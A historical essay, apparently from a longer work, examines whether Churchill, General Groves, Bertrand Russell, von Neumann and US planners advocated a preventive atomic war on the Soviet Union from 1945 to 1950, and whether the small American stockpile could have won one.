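Freeman sees the first study as contingency planning. On this view, Churchill felt that Britain owed it to the Poles to explore every possibility, and when the Chiefs told him that force could not save Poland, he took their advice, as he usually did. Freeman relies partly on the phrase "purely hypothetical contingency". But Churchill used those words when he asked for the second study, about a Soviet attack on Britain, so they are weak evidence of what he meant by the first. The official catalogue's description, "contingency planning against possible Russian aggression", is weak evidence for the same reason.

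Churchill's actions in May and June are better evidence than either phrase. His order to Montgomery supports Milton's view most strongly, because Churchill was instructing a commander and had not yet seen the planners' report. But the order took little effort and was easy to reverse, and the weapons would have been just as useful for defending Western Europe.

Churchill's outburst to Gusev fits better with bargaining than with planning an attack. A leader who had settled on a surprise attack in six weeks would have had good reason to seem friendly. But Gusev thought Churchill was struggling to control himself, so the threats may not have been part of any strategy. There is also no record that Churchill raised the plan with Truman, without whom it could not go ahead. Two days after the Chiefs answered, he turned to defence. When the second study arrived in July, he was on holiday in France,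 painting, and told his doctor that he was not going to look at any papers.

Churchill probably wanted the attack as a real option but had not decided to use it. He might well have pressed for it if the Chiefs had told him it could work. When he met Attlee privately in November 1946, he talked about preventing a Soviet attack. LSE's *Record of the meeting in the Parliamentary Office of the Prime Minister* (1946) records him naming two deterrents, the atomic bomb and the latent strength of Britain and the United States, and asking for about fifty bombs to be kept in Britain. He was in opposition by then and speaking to his successor, so he had reason to sound moderate.

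The Chiefs had refused because of the odds, so Churchill could reconsider if the odds changed. On 18 July 1945, less than six weeks after their answer, Truman told him that the atomic test had succeeded. According to Brooke, who thought him "completely carried away", Churchill said the West now had something that would "redress the balance with the Russians".

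## Who wanted to use the American atomic monopoly against the Soviet Union?

Churchill could talk about redressing the balance, but only the United States had the bomb. A small number of Americans and Britons proposed using the atomic monopoly before it ended in 1949. They asked for four different things:

- an immediate attack, with no demand made first
- an ultimatum, followed by war if Moscow refused
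- a strike on Soviet bomb factories before they could produce a weapon
- a law that would let the president strike first once an enemy was preparing an atomic attack

The proposed law was, at least on paper, for a pre-emptive strike. The other proposals were for preventive war, because they did not depend on any sign that a Soviet attack was near. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who remembered the supporters of preventive war in those years as a "very small but earnest minority".

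### Planning a war and asking for one

In September 1945, the month Japan formally surrendered, Major General Lauris Norstad of the army's air forces sent a study by his staff to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. The study estimated how many atomic bombs the United States needed, based on what it would take to destroy the Soviet capacity for war. Groves thought the number excessive (Groves and Norstad, *Atomic Bomb Production*, 1945).

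Neither man was proposing a war. Military staffs plan for war with any country that might become an enemy, and by then the Soviet Union was the only serious candidate. An officer becomes an advocate of war when he tells the government to start or threaten one.

Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, also counts the Pentagon's secret war plans of 1946 to 1950 as advocacy of preventive war, because some of them featured surprise atomic attacks. But Gentile describes how, by 1948, the plans called for American and British troops to retreat across Germany and try to stop the Soviet army at the Rhine, which makes sense only if the Soviet army had attacked.

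The distinction is sometimes unclear. In February 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed services, wrote a memorandum on preparing industry for war. They wanted the government to recognise early that a war was "practically at hand", since early American entry would bring "important military advantages". They assumed that a war was coming and wanted the country to enter it early, which is close to asking it to strike first. Gentile argues that this thinking came naturally to people who had learned from the bombing of Germany and Japan that wars are won by destroying the enemy's industry. A force built to do that quickly does best if it strikes before the enemy's bombers take off.

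### Groves and the factories

In a January 1946 memorandum on the future of the army, Groves argued that a truly realistic United States would not let any foreign power make or own atomic weapons unless it was a firm ally that Americans trusted completely. If any other country started to make them, he wrote, the United States would destroy that country's capacity to do so before it became a threat. The memorandum is the first paper in the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*.

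Groves was describing what a realistic country would do, and he does not seem to have expected his own to do it. The alternatives he offered were an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons, or lasting supremacy for the United States and its dependable allies. He had already worked on the first. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, from November 1945, he and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American scientific research during the war, considered what to do with the bombs while the powers negotiated. They assumed that the United States would keep making the explosive material, which could later generate power for peaceful purposes.

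Taken literally, Groves's condition for an attack was already met in January 1946, because the Soviet Union had sped up its bomb project after Hiroshima (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). But Groves saw little need to hurry. According to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, he and Bush expected the Soviets to need about twenty years to match the American bomb, far longer than most experts thought. On that forecast the monopoly would have lasted into the 1960s, but it ended less than four years after he wrote.

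His rule would also have been hard to apply. In 1946 the Joint Chiefs, after consulting Groves, wrote in advice since published by the US State Department that any nation producing atomic energy for industry would be a short step from a bomb. They could see no realistic system of inspection that would prevent it from taking that step. To follow Groves's rule, the United States would have had to find Soviet power stations without inspectors and treat them as weapons factories. The Joint Chiefs instead concluded that every effort to establish international control must continue, because the certain alternative was an arms race.

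Bombing even a few Soviet factories could have started a world war. Gentile reports that early American studies found the Soviet army could easily overrun large parts of Western Europe. Stalin would have had every reason to send it. British planners had found the same problem with a quick success in 1945, because the Soviets would decide how large the war became.

### An admiral and several airmen

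Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie asked for more than Groves did. In April 1948 he strongly advocated a preventive war, fought largely with atomic bombs, in a classified memorandum to the navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised on policy. Gentile, who found the memorandum in Ofstie's papers, writes that Ofstie was quite willing to knock "hell out of Moscow". Ofstie also hinted at a surprise attack with bacteria if evidence showed that the Soviets meant to use biological weapons.

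Gentile reports what Ofstie wanted but gives hardly any of his reasons, so it is difficult to judge how Ofstie would have answered an objection. In October 1949, when the navy was fighting the air force over money for bombers, Ofstie told a congressional committee that strategic bombing was militarily unsound and morally wrong. Either he had changed his mind over the previous eighteen months or he was willing to argue both sides.

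Air force officers tended to present a first strike as a form of defence. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of a 1947 report on the bombing of Japan, argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it "builds a military force intended for our eventual destruction", so destroying that force before the enemy could use it would be defensive. In the air force's journal, his colleague Dale Smith argued in 1947 that the best defence was "the first offense in force". Writing there a year later, Colonel Matthew Deichelmann wanted to "enlighten" the public so that the country's leaders would have the power to act against an enemy preparing to attack.

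Anderson's definition depends on the word "intended". Aerial photographs and spies might show that a country was building bombers, but not what its leaders meant to do with them. A Soviet general could also have used the definition to justify attacking the United States first, since it was building bombers that could destroy Soviet industry. In 1950 Anderson openly recommended preventive war to an interviewer, days after the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said something similar in a speech.

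### The Bikini board

The most official proposal came from the board that the Joint Chiefs appointed to evaluate the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The American armed forces exploded two bombs there in July 1946, among 88 target ships and small craft. The Joint Chiefs told the board to consider strategy as well as damage. Its chairman was Karl Compton, a physicist and the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its members included Ofstie and General Albert Wedemeyer. In January 1947 Wedemeyer warned officers that the Soviets would have atomic weapons within a few years and could use them in a surprise attack.

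The board's final report, reproduced in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Proposed Release of an Extracted Version of the Final Report* (1947), contains a careful argument for striking first:

1. No specific defence against the bomb existed, and scientists did not expect to find one. Shelters and dispersal could protect a few small sites but not cities.
2. A surprise attack with many bombs could therefore ensure the defeat of a country that had started out far stronger.
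3. By tradition, the United States waited for an enemy to attack before it used force.
4. Waiting could now mean catastrophe, so offensive measures would be "the only generally effective means of defense".

The board therefore thought the country needed a new legal definition of aggression. Congress would define "incipient attack" to include readying atomic weapons for use against the United States. The president, after consulting the Cabinet, would then have a duty to order an atomic strike if that was necessary to prevent the attack. Congress would revise the definitions periodically and decide whether to keep them secret. The board insisted that only Congress could make war and that it could never delegate this power. In practice, though, these standing orders would have let the president decide when the war began.

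The proposal was mostly for a pre-emptive strike, but one clause could have allowed a preventive war. The board wrote that one nation might process and stockpile fissionable material (the explosive part of a bomb) without committing aggression, while the same acts by another nation might "call for swift action". Congress could have used that clause to order an attack on the Soviet Union for making the material for its first bomb, which would have been very close to what Groves had described.

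Still, the board worried mainly about the years after the monopoly. The members wrote that as long as only the United States had the bomb, the country could choose whether to use it, even against a country that attacked. Their first recommendation was that the Joint Chiefs keep supporting plans for a guaranteed international peace. They also knew that their scheme required a far better intelligence service than the country had ever had.

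The board held its last meeting in June 1947. By 30 July a copy of the report had gone to President Truman's naval aide on the orders of James Forrestal, the secretary of the navy (Parsons 1947, *Final Report of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Evaluation Board*). Forrestal became the first secretary of defense that September.

The Joint Chiefs then considered how much of the report the public should be allowed to read. They and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that now ran the bomb programme, cut technical and military secrets. The Joint Chiefs also bracketed the passages on aggression and striking first, as "basically of a political nature and thus beyond their purview", and asked that Truman look at them before he released the report. Gentile takes this to mean that they agreed the president should consider a new strategy. He is right that they made no attempt to discredit the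 idea, but they were reviewing the report for publication and declined to give an opinion on the policy itself.

Compton did not object to the brackets. He told the Joint Chiefs that the board had achieved part of its purpose just by bringing the passages to the president's attention, though its members unanimously believed the public should hear about them too. He asked for two changes in case Truman cut the passages. The first added a phrase to the explanatory note saying that higher authority had ordered some of the deletions. The second, more important change was to a sentence saying that if an enemy "prepares an attack", the United States should overwhelm him before he could do serious damage. Compton asked to replace "prepares an attack" with "attacks", which would have changed the recommendation from striking first to striking back. The Joint Chiefs agreed to both changes.

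Forrestal sent the papers on to Truman with a covering letter. According to Gentile, Forrestal pointed out in it that the bracketed passages concerned a law making it the president's duty to order "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Gentile thinks Forrestal chose this odd word to avoid fully endorsing preventive war. But Forrestal was repeating the language of the board, which had recommended "atomic bomb retaliation" for an attack that had not yet happened, so the letter reveals little about his own views.

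### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell is probably the most famous advocate of using the monopoly, and the most disputed, partly because he later denied it. He wanted a world government, or at least international control of atomic energy, because he expected that sovereign states with atomic bombs would eventually destroy each other. Perkins separates three positions that people tend to run together when they say that Russell favoured preventive war:

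- **Unconditional war.** The West ought to attack the Soviet Union now or in the near future.
- **A threat expected to work.** The West ought to go to war unless the Soviets accept international control, and they will probably accept it.
- **A threat expected to fail.** The West ought to go to war unless the Soviets accept international control, and they will probably refuse.

Perkins argues that the difference matters morally because someone who expects the threat to work is not recommending a policy he believes will lead to war.

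Russell rejected unconditional war from the start. In a letter of September 1945 he wrote that only an American war on Russia, ending in a world empire maintained with the atomic bomb, could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. A month later he published his conditions for a justified war. The opposing state must have refused to join a world government and be beyond peaceful persuasion, the war must be winnable without exhausting the victors, the world government must be democratic, and the purpose must be to make future wars less likely.

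Perkins finds that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war and expected the threat to work. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society in London that a powerful alliance could invite Russia to join and say "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think Russia would agree. If it did not, he said, the world might survive the war, provided it came soon.

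By then Russell had reason to doubt that a threat would work. In June 1946 the United States had proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union answered with its own plan, and the talks had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe think any of several causes, including mistrust and conflicting interests around the world, would have been enough to make them fail. The Soviets had refused an offer rather than a threat, so the failure did not prove Russell wrong, but he had little evidence that a threat would change their minds.

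He lost this confidence in 1948, after communists took power in Czechoslovakia. In March he still recommended the threat but said he had "no opinion" on whether it would succeed. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille that communism "must be wiped out" and that "I do not think the Russians will yield without war". In the same letter he predicted that the Red Army would first overrun Western Europe, with ruinous results, but he still thought the war worth fighting.

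This threat was expected to fail, and Perkins calls it "morally offensive, if not indefensible". It also broke Russell's own condition that a just war must not exhaust the victors. When someone issues an ultimatum he expects the other side to refuse, there is very little difference between conditional and unconditional war.

### The dispute over Russell

Perkins defends Russell against four critics. The journalist I. F. Stone summarised Russell's advice as dropping one more bomb, this time on Russia, and left out the ultimatum. Alan Ryan, who wrote a study of Russell's politics, claimed that the probability of war was always part of the proposal. Perkins is right that Russell said the opposite several times before 1948.

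The philosopher Douglas Lackey made a better objection: anyone who demands that a state give up its sovereignty knows it will refuse, so the ultimatum is a formality. Perkins replies that Russell wanted the Soviets to give up only the right to arm and make war, and would have let them keep socialism. That answers the charge as Lackey put it. But Stalin would have had to trust a world government dominated by his rivals to leave his regime alone once he had disarmed, and Russell never explained why Stalin would.

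Perkins's moral distinction also has a problem that he doesn't fully address. Russell said in a 1959 interview that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". So even in his optimistic years, Russell was prepared to start an atomic war if he had misjudged Stalin.

Ronald Clark, Russell's biographer, accused him of covering up what he had said. Much of that quarrel goes back to a talk at Westminster School in November 1948, where an audience member asked about Britain's chances in another war. Russell answered that if Russian aggression continued, the choices were war before Russia had atomic bombs, war afterwards, or submission. He called submission unthinkable, and the choice between the other two seemed clear to him. Newspapers reported that he had called for war. Perkins points out that Russell was comparing two wars, and that in the talk itself he had recommended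 strengthening the Western alliance so that Russia would see it could not win. But Russell also said that the alliance must "impose itself upon the whole world", which made the reporters' mistake easy to make.

Russell denied in 1948 that he had urged immediate war, and in 1953 he called the claim that he had supported preventive atomic war a communist invention. Perkins shows that the denials were true in the sense that Russell had not supported unconditional war, and that in 1951 he had openly admitted to having once favoured threats. His later confessions were less accurate. After Marseille published the letter in 1954, Russell said that in 1948 he had favoured a threat he thought very likely to work, the reverse of what he had told Marseille. Perkins suspects that Russell wanted to protect his standing in the peace movement. This is plausible, but no document confirms it.

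Russell had not entirely given up the idea by the end of 1948. On 3 September 1949 he published an article urging the West to use its temporary advantage to insist on world government, "even to the point of war, if necessary". The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb five days earlier, but nobody in the West knew yet.

### Churchill in opposition

In November 1946, Churchill told Attlee that Britain should have about fifty atomic bombs as a deterrent, and claimed that an agreement with Roosevelt entitled Britain to them. He thought Britain should make its own if the Americans refused. *From the record of the meeting in the Parliamentary Office* traces his claim about the agreement to a note that he and Roosevelt had agreed in September 1944, which does not mention fifty bombs. Churchill did not propose war at the meeting.

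The evidence that Churchill later wanted to attack comes from other people's reports of private conversations. The most dramatic is a Federal Bureau of Investigation memorandum about Styles Bridges, a Republican senator who met Churchill in 1947. According to Bridges, Churchill wanted him to persuade Truman to attack the Soviet Union and thought that an atomic bomb on the Kremlin would make the rest easy. The memorandum is someone else's record of what Bridges remembered, so it is weak evidence on its own.

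Lewis Douglas, the American ambassador in London, is a better source. In April 1948 he reported to Washington that Churchill believed the time had come to tell the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany and withdraw to the Polish border, or the West would destroy their cities. Churchill thought they would yield. Douglas wrote at the time and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. In Perkins's terms, this was a threat expected to work, and Churchill favored it at almost the same time that Russell stopped believing such a threat would work. That October Churchill made a milder version of the argument in public, telling the Conservative Party that the West would get a better settlement if it made its demands while it alone had the bomb.

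Churchill was repeating the logic of his May 1945 telegram, but with atomic bombs as the source of Western leverage instead of armies that were about to leave. In 1948, however, he demanded territory. Even if Stalin had fully agreed, Soviet scientists would have kept building their bomb, and within a year or two the West would have faced a nuclear-armed Soviet Union with a grievance.

### Von Neumann's remark

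The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, is the usual example of someone who wanted an immediate attack. He supposedly said that if you proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if you said five o'clock, he would ask why not one. The journalist Clay Blair published the remark in *Life* magazine in February 1957, a few weeks after von Neumann died. Blair dated it to 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

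Von Neumann was certainly hostile to the Soviet Union, and Blair described him as a supporter of preventive war. But a quip that a magazine printed after his death is poor evidence of a considered position. Its one point is about timing, and it holds only if war is certain and every hour of delay makes it worse, both of which were in dispute. The quip is not a game-theoretic proof of the case for attacking, though people sometimes treat it as one.

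### The argument they shared

None of these people wrote out the whole case, but most of them relied on parts of it. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. The Soviet Union will build atomic bombs within a few years unless someone stops it.
2. Once it has them, there is a serious risk that it will start an atomic war or force the West to submit, and neither treaties nor fear of retaliation will reliably prevent this.
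3. A war after that point would be far worse for the West than a war during the monopoly.
4. The United States can win a war now at a bearable cost, or can get what it wants by threatening one.
5. The result would last, so the danger would not simply return a few years later.
6. The United States should therefore attack, or threaten to attack, while it still has the monopoly.

A little arithmetic shows why this attracted intelligent people. Let *p* be the chance that the Soviets give in to an ultimatum, *q* the chance of an atomic war later if the West does nothing, and *r* the chance of one later even after the ultimatum or the war. Let *N* be the cost of a war now and *L* the cost of a war later. Leaving out all other costs, the ultimatum is better than waiting if

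(1 − *p*) × *N* < (*q* − *r*) × *L*

If a later war would be ten times as bad as a war now, war now is the better choice as long as it lowers the risk of the later war by more than ten percentage points, even if the Soviets are certain to refuse. If there is an 80 per cent chance that they give in, a reduction of just over two points is enough. The argument can therefore hold even if a later war is unlikely, but only if the attack would remove most of the danger and a war now would be much less terrible than a war later.

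The first premise turned out to be true, and sooner than Groves expected. The third was reasonable too, since a country without atomic bombs could not use them against Western cities. The gaps were elsewhere:

| Advocate | What he or they left unproved |
|---|---|
| Groves | That the United States could find the factories and destroy them without a general war (premise 4) |
| Ofstie | That the Soviets would attack if left alone (premise 2), at least in what Gentile reports of his memorandum |
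| Bikini board | That anyone could tell a country preparing to attack from one building bombs to protect itself (premise 2) |
| Russell, 1945–47 | That Stalin would give in to a threat (premise 4) |
| Russell, May 1948 | That a war which ruined Western Europe was a bearable cost (premise 4) |
| Churchill, 1948 | That a Soviet withdrawal from Germany would end the danger (premise 5) |
| Von Neumann | Nearly everything, since the remark assumes that war is certain |

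The argument depends most on the second premise, and its supporters often relied on comparing Stalin with Hitler. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study written for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, attributes to Russell, Churchill and others the view that the West should have fought Stalin early, as it should have fought Hitler. The American diplomat George Kennan thought Stalin was much less of a gambler than Hitler. Early American military studies, as Gentile summarises them, also predicted that the Soviets would avoid a major war for several years, and that if one came it would be because Moscow had misjudged the risks. An ultimatum with a deadline could easily have led to such a misjudgement.

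If Kennan was right, the West had another option besides war now, war later and submission. It could keep its advantage for as long as possible, protect its allies and wait for the Soviet Union to change. Russell had suggested something like this in October 1945, in the same article that contained his conditions for a just war. He wrote that the United States could keep the bomb for the time being and lead an alliance that no one could defeat, "at a cost immeasurably less than that of another war".

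## Could the United States have won an atomic war before 1950?

Most of the people who wanted to use the atomic monopoly assumed that the United States could beat the Soviet Union with the bombs it had. Groves knew how many bombs there were, but few others did, and even the officers who wrote the war plans had to guess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012) describes how planners working on the first joint plan for an atomic war, in 1946, wanted to drop 196 bombs on twenty Soviet cities when the United States had nine.

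### Bombs, bombers and bases

The official totals below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The last column gives the higher figures from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group.

| Year | Official stockpile | Bombs built that year | NRDC estimate, end of year |
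|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 369 |

The two series probably differ because they count the same stockpile at different times of year. Each NRDC figure is the average of the official figures for that year and the next, rounded up to a whole bomb. This suggests that the official figures are totals from around the middle of the year, and that the NRDC averaged them to estimate the total each December. If so, the United States had roughly 190 bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first.

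The fifty atomic bombs the United States had in 1948 were small by later standards. Their combined yield was 1.25 megatons, while a single hydrogen bomb the country tested in 1954 yielded 15 megatons, according to the historian David Holloway in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*.

The bombs in the stockpile were also not ready to drop. They were stored in parts in the United States, and a trained team needed about two days to assemble one. In 1947 the armed forces had no assembly teams, as American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) recounts, and far too few parts for the 400 bombs they thought it would take to defeat the Soviet Union. Someone present when Truman learned the true state of the stockpile recalled that the president "looked grim and gray".

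The United States also had few aircraft that could carry the bombs. Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, counts only twenty-two in 1947. All were B-29s, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, and they belonged to Strategic Air Command, which the air force had set up the year before for long-range bombing. In 1949 only 44 per cent of the command's aircraft were ready for combat. The B-29 could not fly from American soil to the Soviet Union and back, so the planners needed airfields in Britain, Egypt and Okinawa. The Cairo-Suez area had just one runway long enough for it.

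Strategic Air Command's April 1950 briefing, *Commanders Conference, United States Air Force* (1950), is the clearest account of how an attack would have worked. By then the American atomic monopoly had been over for eight months, and General Curtis LeMay had spent eighteen months rebuilding the command. About half of its 512 bombers could carry the bomb. Once the order came, aircraft would collect bomb parts from storage sites and fly to Britain with five assembly teams, while a sixth team went to Alaska. The first attack would start six days after the order.

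The briefing officers were frank about what could go wrong. Three of the eight British bases had runways too short for B-29s, and only three had the essential equipment. A few heavy machine guns protected the bases from air attack. Strategic Air Command had no fighters that could escort its bombers over such distances, and the air transport service could fly only about 260 of the 360 cargo flights it needed.

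Britain's part in the plan would have given its government something close to a veto over a preventive war. Before attacking, an American president would have had to persuade Attlee to allow the use of British airfields, which would then have been the obvious target for Soviet retaliation.

### From Pincher to Offtackle

In all the main American war plans of these years, the Soviet Union starts the war. The plans are still the best evidence of what an American attack would have led to, because the Soviet army could have marched west no matter who started the war.

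In Pincher, a 1946 plan, the planners imagined a Soviet invasion of the Middle East and an attack on Western Europe at nearly the same time. They counted 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from Soviet satellites, against 17 Western ones. They expected to lose most of the continent and hoped, at best, to make a stand in Italy or Spain. Bombers would attack Soviet industry while the United States mobilised for an invasion. The planners hoped the bombing might make the invasion unnecessary.

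Broiler, in late 1947, was more specific about the bombing and called for dropping 34 atomic bombs on 24 cities, including seven on Moscow. It assumed that at least a hundred bombs would be available, although the official count that year was thirteen. Some targets were so far away that air force leaders quietly accepted that the crews would not be able to fly home.

American planners had at first intended to withdraw from Europe. Gentile writes that they adopted the retreat to the Rhine partly to keep the European allies together. They did not expect to hold the river for long. In Halfmoon, the emergency plan of 1948, Western troops would eventually escape through French and Italian ports. The atomic counter-attack would begin about fifteen days into the war, and the Allies would later invade to retake the continent.

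In early 1949, Halfmoon was expanded into Trojan, which targeted seventy cities. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the number of bombs at 133 and Battle at 147, and by the middle of that year the stockpile could supply either. Offtackle, which the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949, called for 220 bombs on 104 cities. The planners did not expect even that many to stop the Soviet advance. In Holloway's summary, the Allies would lose Western Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and then fight their way back as they had between 1942 and 1945.

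Supporters of a first strike could have replied that an attacker chooses the day. The United States could have moved its bombers to Britain beforehand, so that the delay came before the war, and then caught Soviet defences off guard. Truman sent B-29s to Europe in July 1948 as a show of resolve during the Berlin crisis (they were not equipped for atomic bombs), so American bombers could have arrived in Britain without everyone concluding that war had begun. But surprise would have done little about the Soviet divisions in Germany, which were why the planners expected to lose the continent.

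### The Harmon report

In October 1948 Forrestal asked the Joint Chiefs what an atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. They gave the job to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force. The committee's report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), was finished on 12 May 1949, three and a half months before the Soviet test. It examined the attack planned in Trojan, on seventy cities over about thirty days. The officers' instructions were to assume that every bomb reached its target, because the Joint Chiefs were having a separate study done of the bombers' chances of getting through.

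The committee had hoped to calculate the damage factory by factory, but the Americans knew too little about Soviet factories. It studied seven industries in detail. For industry as a whole, it calculated how much of the Soviet Union's urban area the bombs would destroy, assuming that factories were mostly where people lived. It estimated that 20 to 30 per cent of industry would be seriously damaged. After allowing for dead and injured workers and general disruption, it concluded that the Soviet Union would lose 30 to 40 per cent of its industrial capacity.

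The damage would be very uneven:

| Industry | Capacity the committee expected to be severely damaged |
|---|---|
| High-grade aviation fuel | 70–95% |
| Aircraft engines | 65–80% |
| Oil refining | 60–75% |
| Synthetic rubber | 50–60% |
| Aircraft assembly | 45–55% |
| Raw steel | 35–50% |
| Machine tools | 25–30% |
| Electric power | negligible |

The committee estimated that the attack would cause as many as 2.7 million deaths and another 4 million casualties among the 28 million people in the seventy cities. It did not expect the attack to end the war. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Fuel shortages would later slow it, but the committee could not say when, because nobody knew how much fuel the Soviet Union had stored. The industrial losses would not be permanent. Germany had increased its arms production until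 1944 despite heavy bombing, and the committee expected Soviet workers to attempt similar repairs. They would have great difficulty, since their steel, oil and rail industries were already working at full capacity.

The Harmon committee did not think the bombing would make the Soviet Union surrender or "critically weaken the power of Soviet leadership to dominate the people". It expected the attacks to confirm government propaganda about foreigners for most Soviet citizens and make them more willing to fight. A minority might hope to be freed from oppression, and people in the satellite countries might turn to sabotage. The committee also thought the shock would create a crisis that Western armies and propagandists could exploit if they acted quickly. But according to the war plans, those armies would have been retreating to the Rhine at the time.

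In July 1949 the Joint Chiefs accepted most of the report but called its findings on morale "informed opinions" about a controversial subject (their comments are in the archive copy of Harmon and colleagues). This was reasonable, and other American officials did disagree with the committee. The CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb*, written after the Soviet test, called the Soviet regime "peculiarly vulnerable" to atomic attack. It argued that Moscow controlled everything, so destroying the city might lead to "complete disintegration and revolution". Neither group had much evidence, but the Harmon committee's view seems more likely, because much of the Soviet government had left Moscow in 1941 as the German army approached, and the state had survived.

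A preventive war would probably have made Soviet citizens even more determined than the committee forecast. The committee examined a war that the Soviet Union had started. If the United States had attacked first, the Soviet government's claims about foreign aggression would have been true.

A short paragraph on atomic plants contained the worst news for anyone who wanted war in order to stop the Soviet bomb. The Americans had reserved some bombs for these plants but did not know enough about the plants to assign any. The committee also had no evidence that the attack on the seventy cities would destroy a significant part of the Soviet atomic programme. The general chaos would surely have slowed the programme, but the United States could have killed more than two million people without destroying it.

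Even so, the committee called the advantages of using the bomb early in a war "transcending", because nothing else could do so much damage so fast.

### How many targets would the bombers have destroyed?

Because the Harmon committee left out losses, its figures show what Trojan would have achieved if everything had gone right. A rough estimate for the middle of 1949 needs three assumptions:

1. The United States sends 133 bombs, each on its own aircraft, and all of them work.
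2. Soviet defences shoot down a third of these aircraft before they drop their bombs.
3. Of the bombs dropped, 70 per cent destroy their targets.

The number of targets destroyed is then

133 × 2/3 × 0.7 ≈ 62

or a little under half.

The second assumption is based on work by the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a Pentagon team. According to Rocky Flats Facts' *America's Plans for War Against the Soviet Union, 1945-1950*, twenty-two officers and civilians evaluated the Offtackle air offensive, and the results went to Truman in January 1950. According to Battle, the evaluators expected the command to lose a third of its bombers in night attacks and half in daylight. At the daylight loss rate, the number of targets destroyed falls to about 47.

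The estimate pessimistically assumes that every lost bomber goes down before it drops its bomb. If half of the night losses came on the way home, the total would rise to 78. The command also planned to surround each atomic bomber with two to four other bombers to confuse the defences, which might have saved some of the atomic bombers. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out breakdowns, faulty bombs and crews who never found the right city.

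The 70 per cent comes from the Harmon committee, which used it as a standard when calculating damage to particular factories. It expected half the bombs to land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point, and Strategic Air Command put the bomb's destructive radius at 5,000 feet. If the misses follow a normal bell-shaped pattern in every direction, the chance that a bomb lands within 5,000 feet of the aiming point is

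1 − 0.5^((5,000/3,000)²) ≈ 85 per cent

A lower figure for factories makes sense because many were some distance from the aiming point. Even 70 per cent may be too high, because the command had measured its accuracy in practice runs over American cities such as Phoenix and Sacramento, where crews faced no enemy fire.

The committee also calculated that if only some of the bombs arrived, the area destroyed and the number of deaths would fall roughly in proportion. If two-thirds arrived, about two million people would die. Scaling the industrial loss in the same way gives 20 to 27 per cent, but this is only a rough guide, because the committee warned that such scaling does not work for individual industries.

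The same calculation gives six targets for 1947. For the middle of 1948, a few months after Churchill and Russell had recommended ultimatums, it gives 23 with all fifty bombs.

### When would the monopoly end?

Advocates of preventive war needed to know roughly when the American atomic monopoly would end. In early 1946, American military planners estimated that the Soviet Union needed two years for research and three more to build the mines, power supply and factories, which meant a bomb in about 1951. A few months later they thought a Soviet bomb was unlikely before 1948 and might take until 1956. Farquhar's *A Need to Know* gives both estimates. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, within the second range, but an eight-year range was too wide to be much use in setting a deadline for war.

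Later forecasts were too optimistic. Bushwacker, a 1948 plan for an imaginary war in 1952, assumed that the Soviet Union would still have no bomb. In July 1949, less than two months before the Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Soviet leaders had also been too optimistic. Holloway notes that their test came twenty months after the target they had set in 1946.

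Errors of this size would have ruined the timing of a preventive war. A president who feared a Soviet bomb in 1948 would have had to attack in 1947, with about thirteen bombs. A president who trusted the CIA could have kept building bombs until 1952, three years after the American monopoly ended.

The surprise did less harm than it might have, because the Soviet arsenal grew slowly at first. Holloway reports that the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for a second bomb only in November 1949 and for a third only at the end of December. After the test, the CIA tentatively predicted that the Soviets would have 100 bombs during 1953 and 200 at some point between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. The United States already had 299 by mid-1950.

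For most of the period when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it had too few to do what the advocates of preventive war wanted. It was better equipped to attack the Soviet Union in the year after its monopoly ended than at any time during it, but by then the Soviets might have retaliated by dropping an atomic bomb on London.

### Would a country set on war have built more bombs?

All these numbers come from a country that had decided not to fight. If the government had wanted war, it could have kept its bomb factories and air force on a wartime footing after August 1945 and perhaps had hundreds of bombs by 1948. It also would have needed only to make the Soviet Union surrender, not to destroy it, and Japan had surrendered after two atomic bombs.

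The point about production has a lot of truth to it. The United States built four bombs in 1947 and 264 in 1950. According to Battle, the armed services asked for $29 billion for the 1950 budget year, and Truman proposed about $14 billion, partly because he feared that rearming would provoke the Soviet Union. If bomb production had run two years ahead of its actual schedule, the stockpile would have reached 170 in mid-1947 and 299 in mid-1948. It would have passed 400, the number the military thought it needed, in early 1949.

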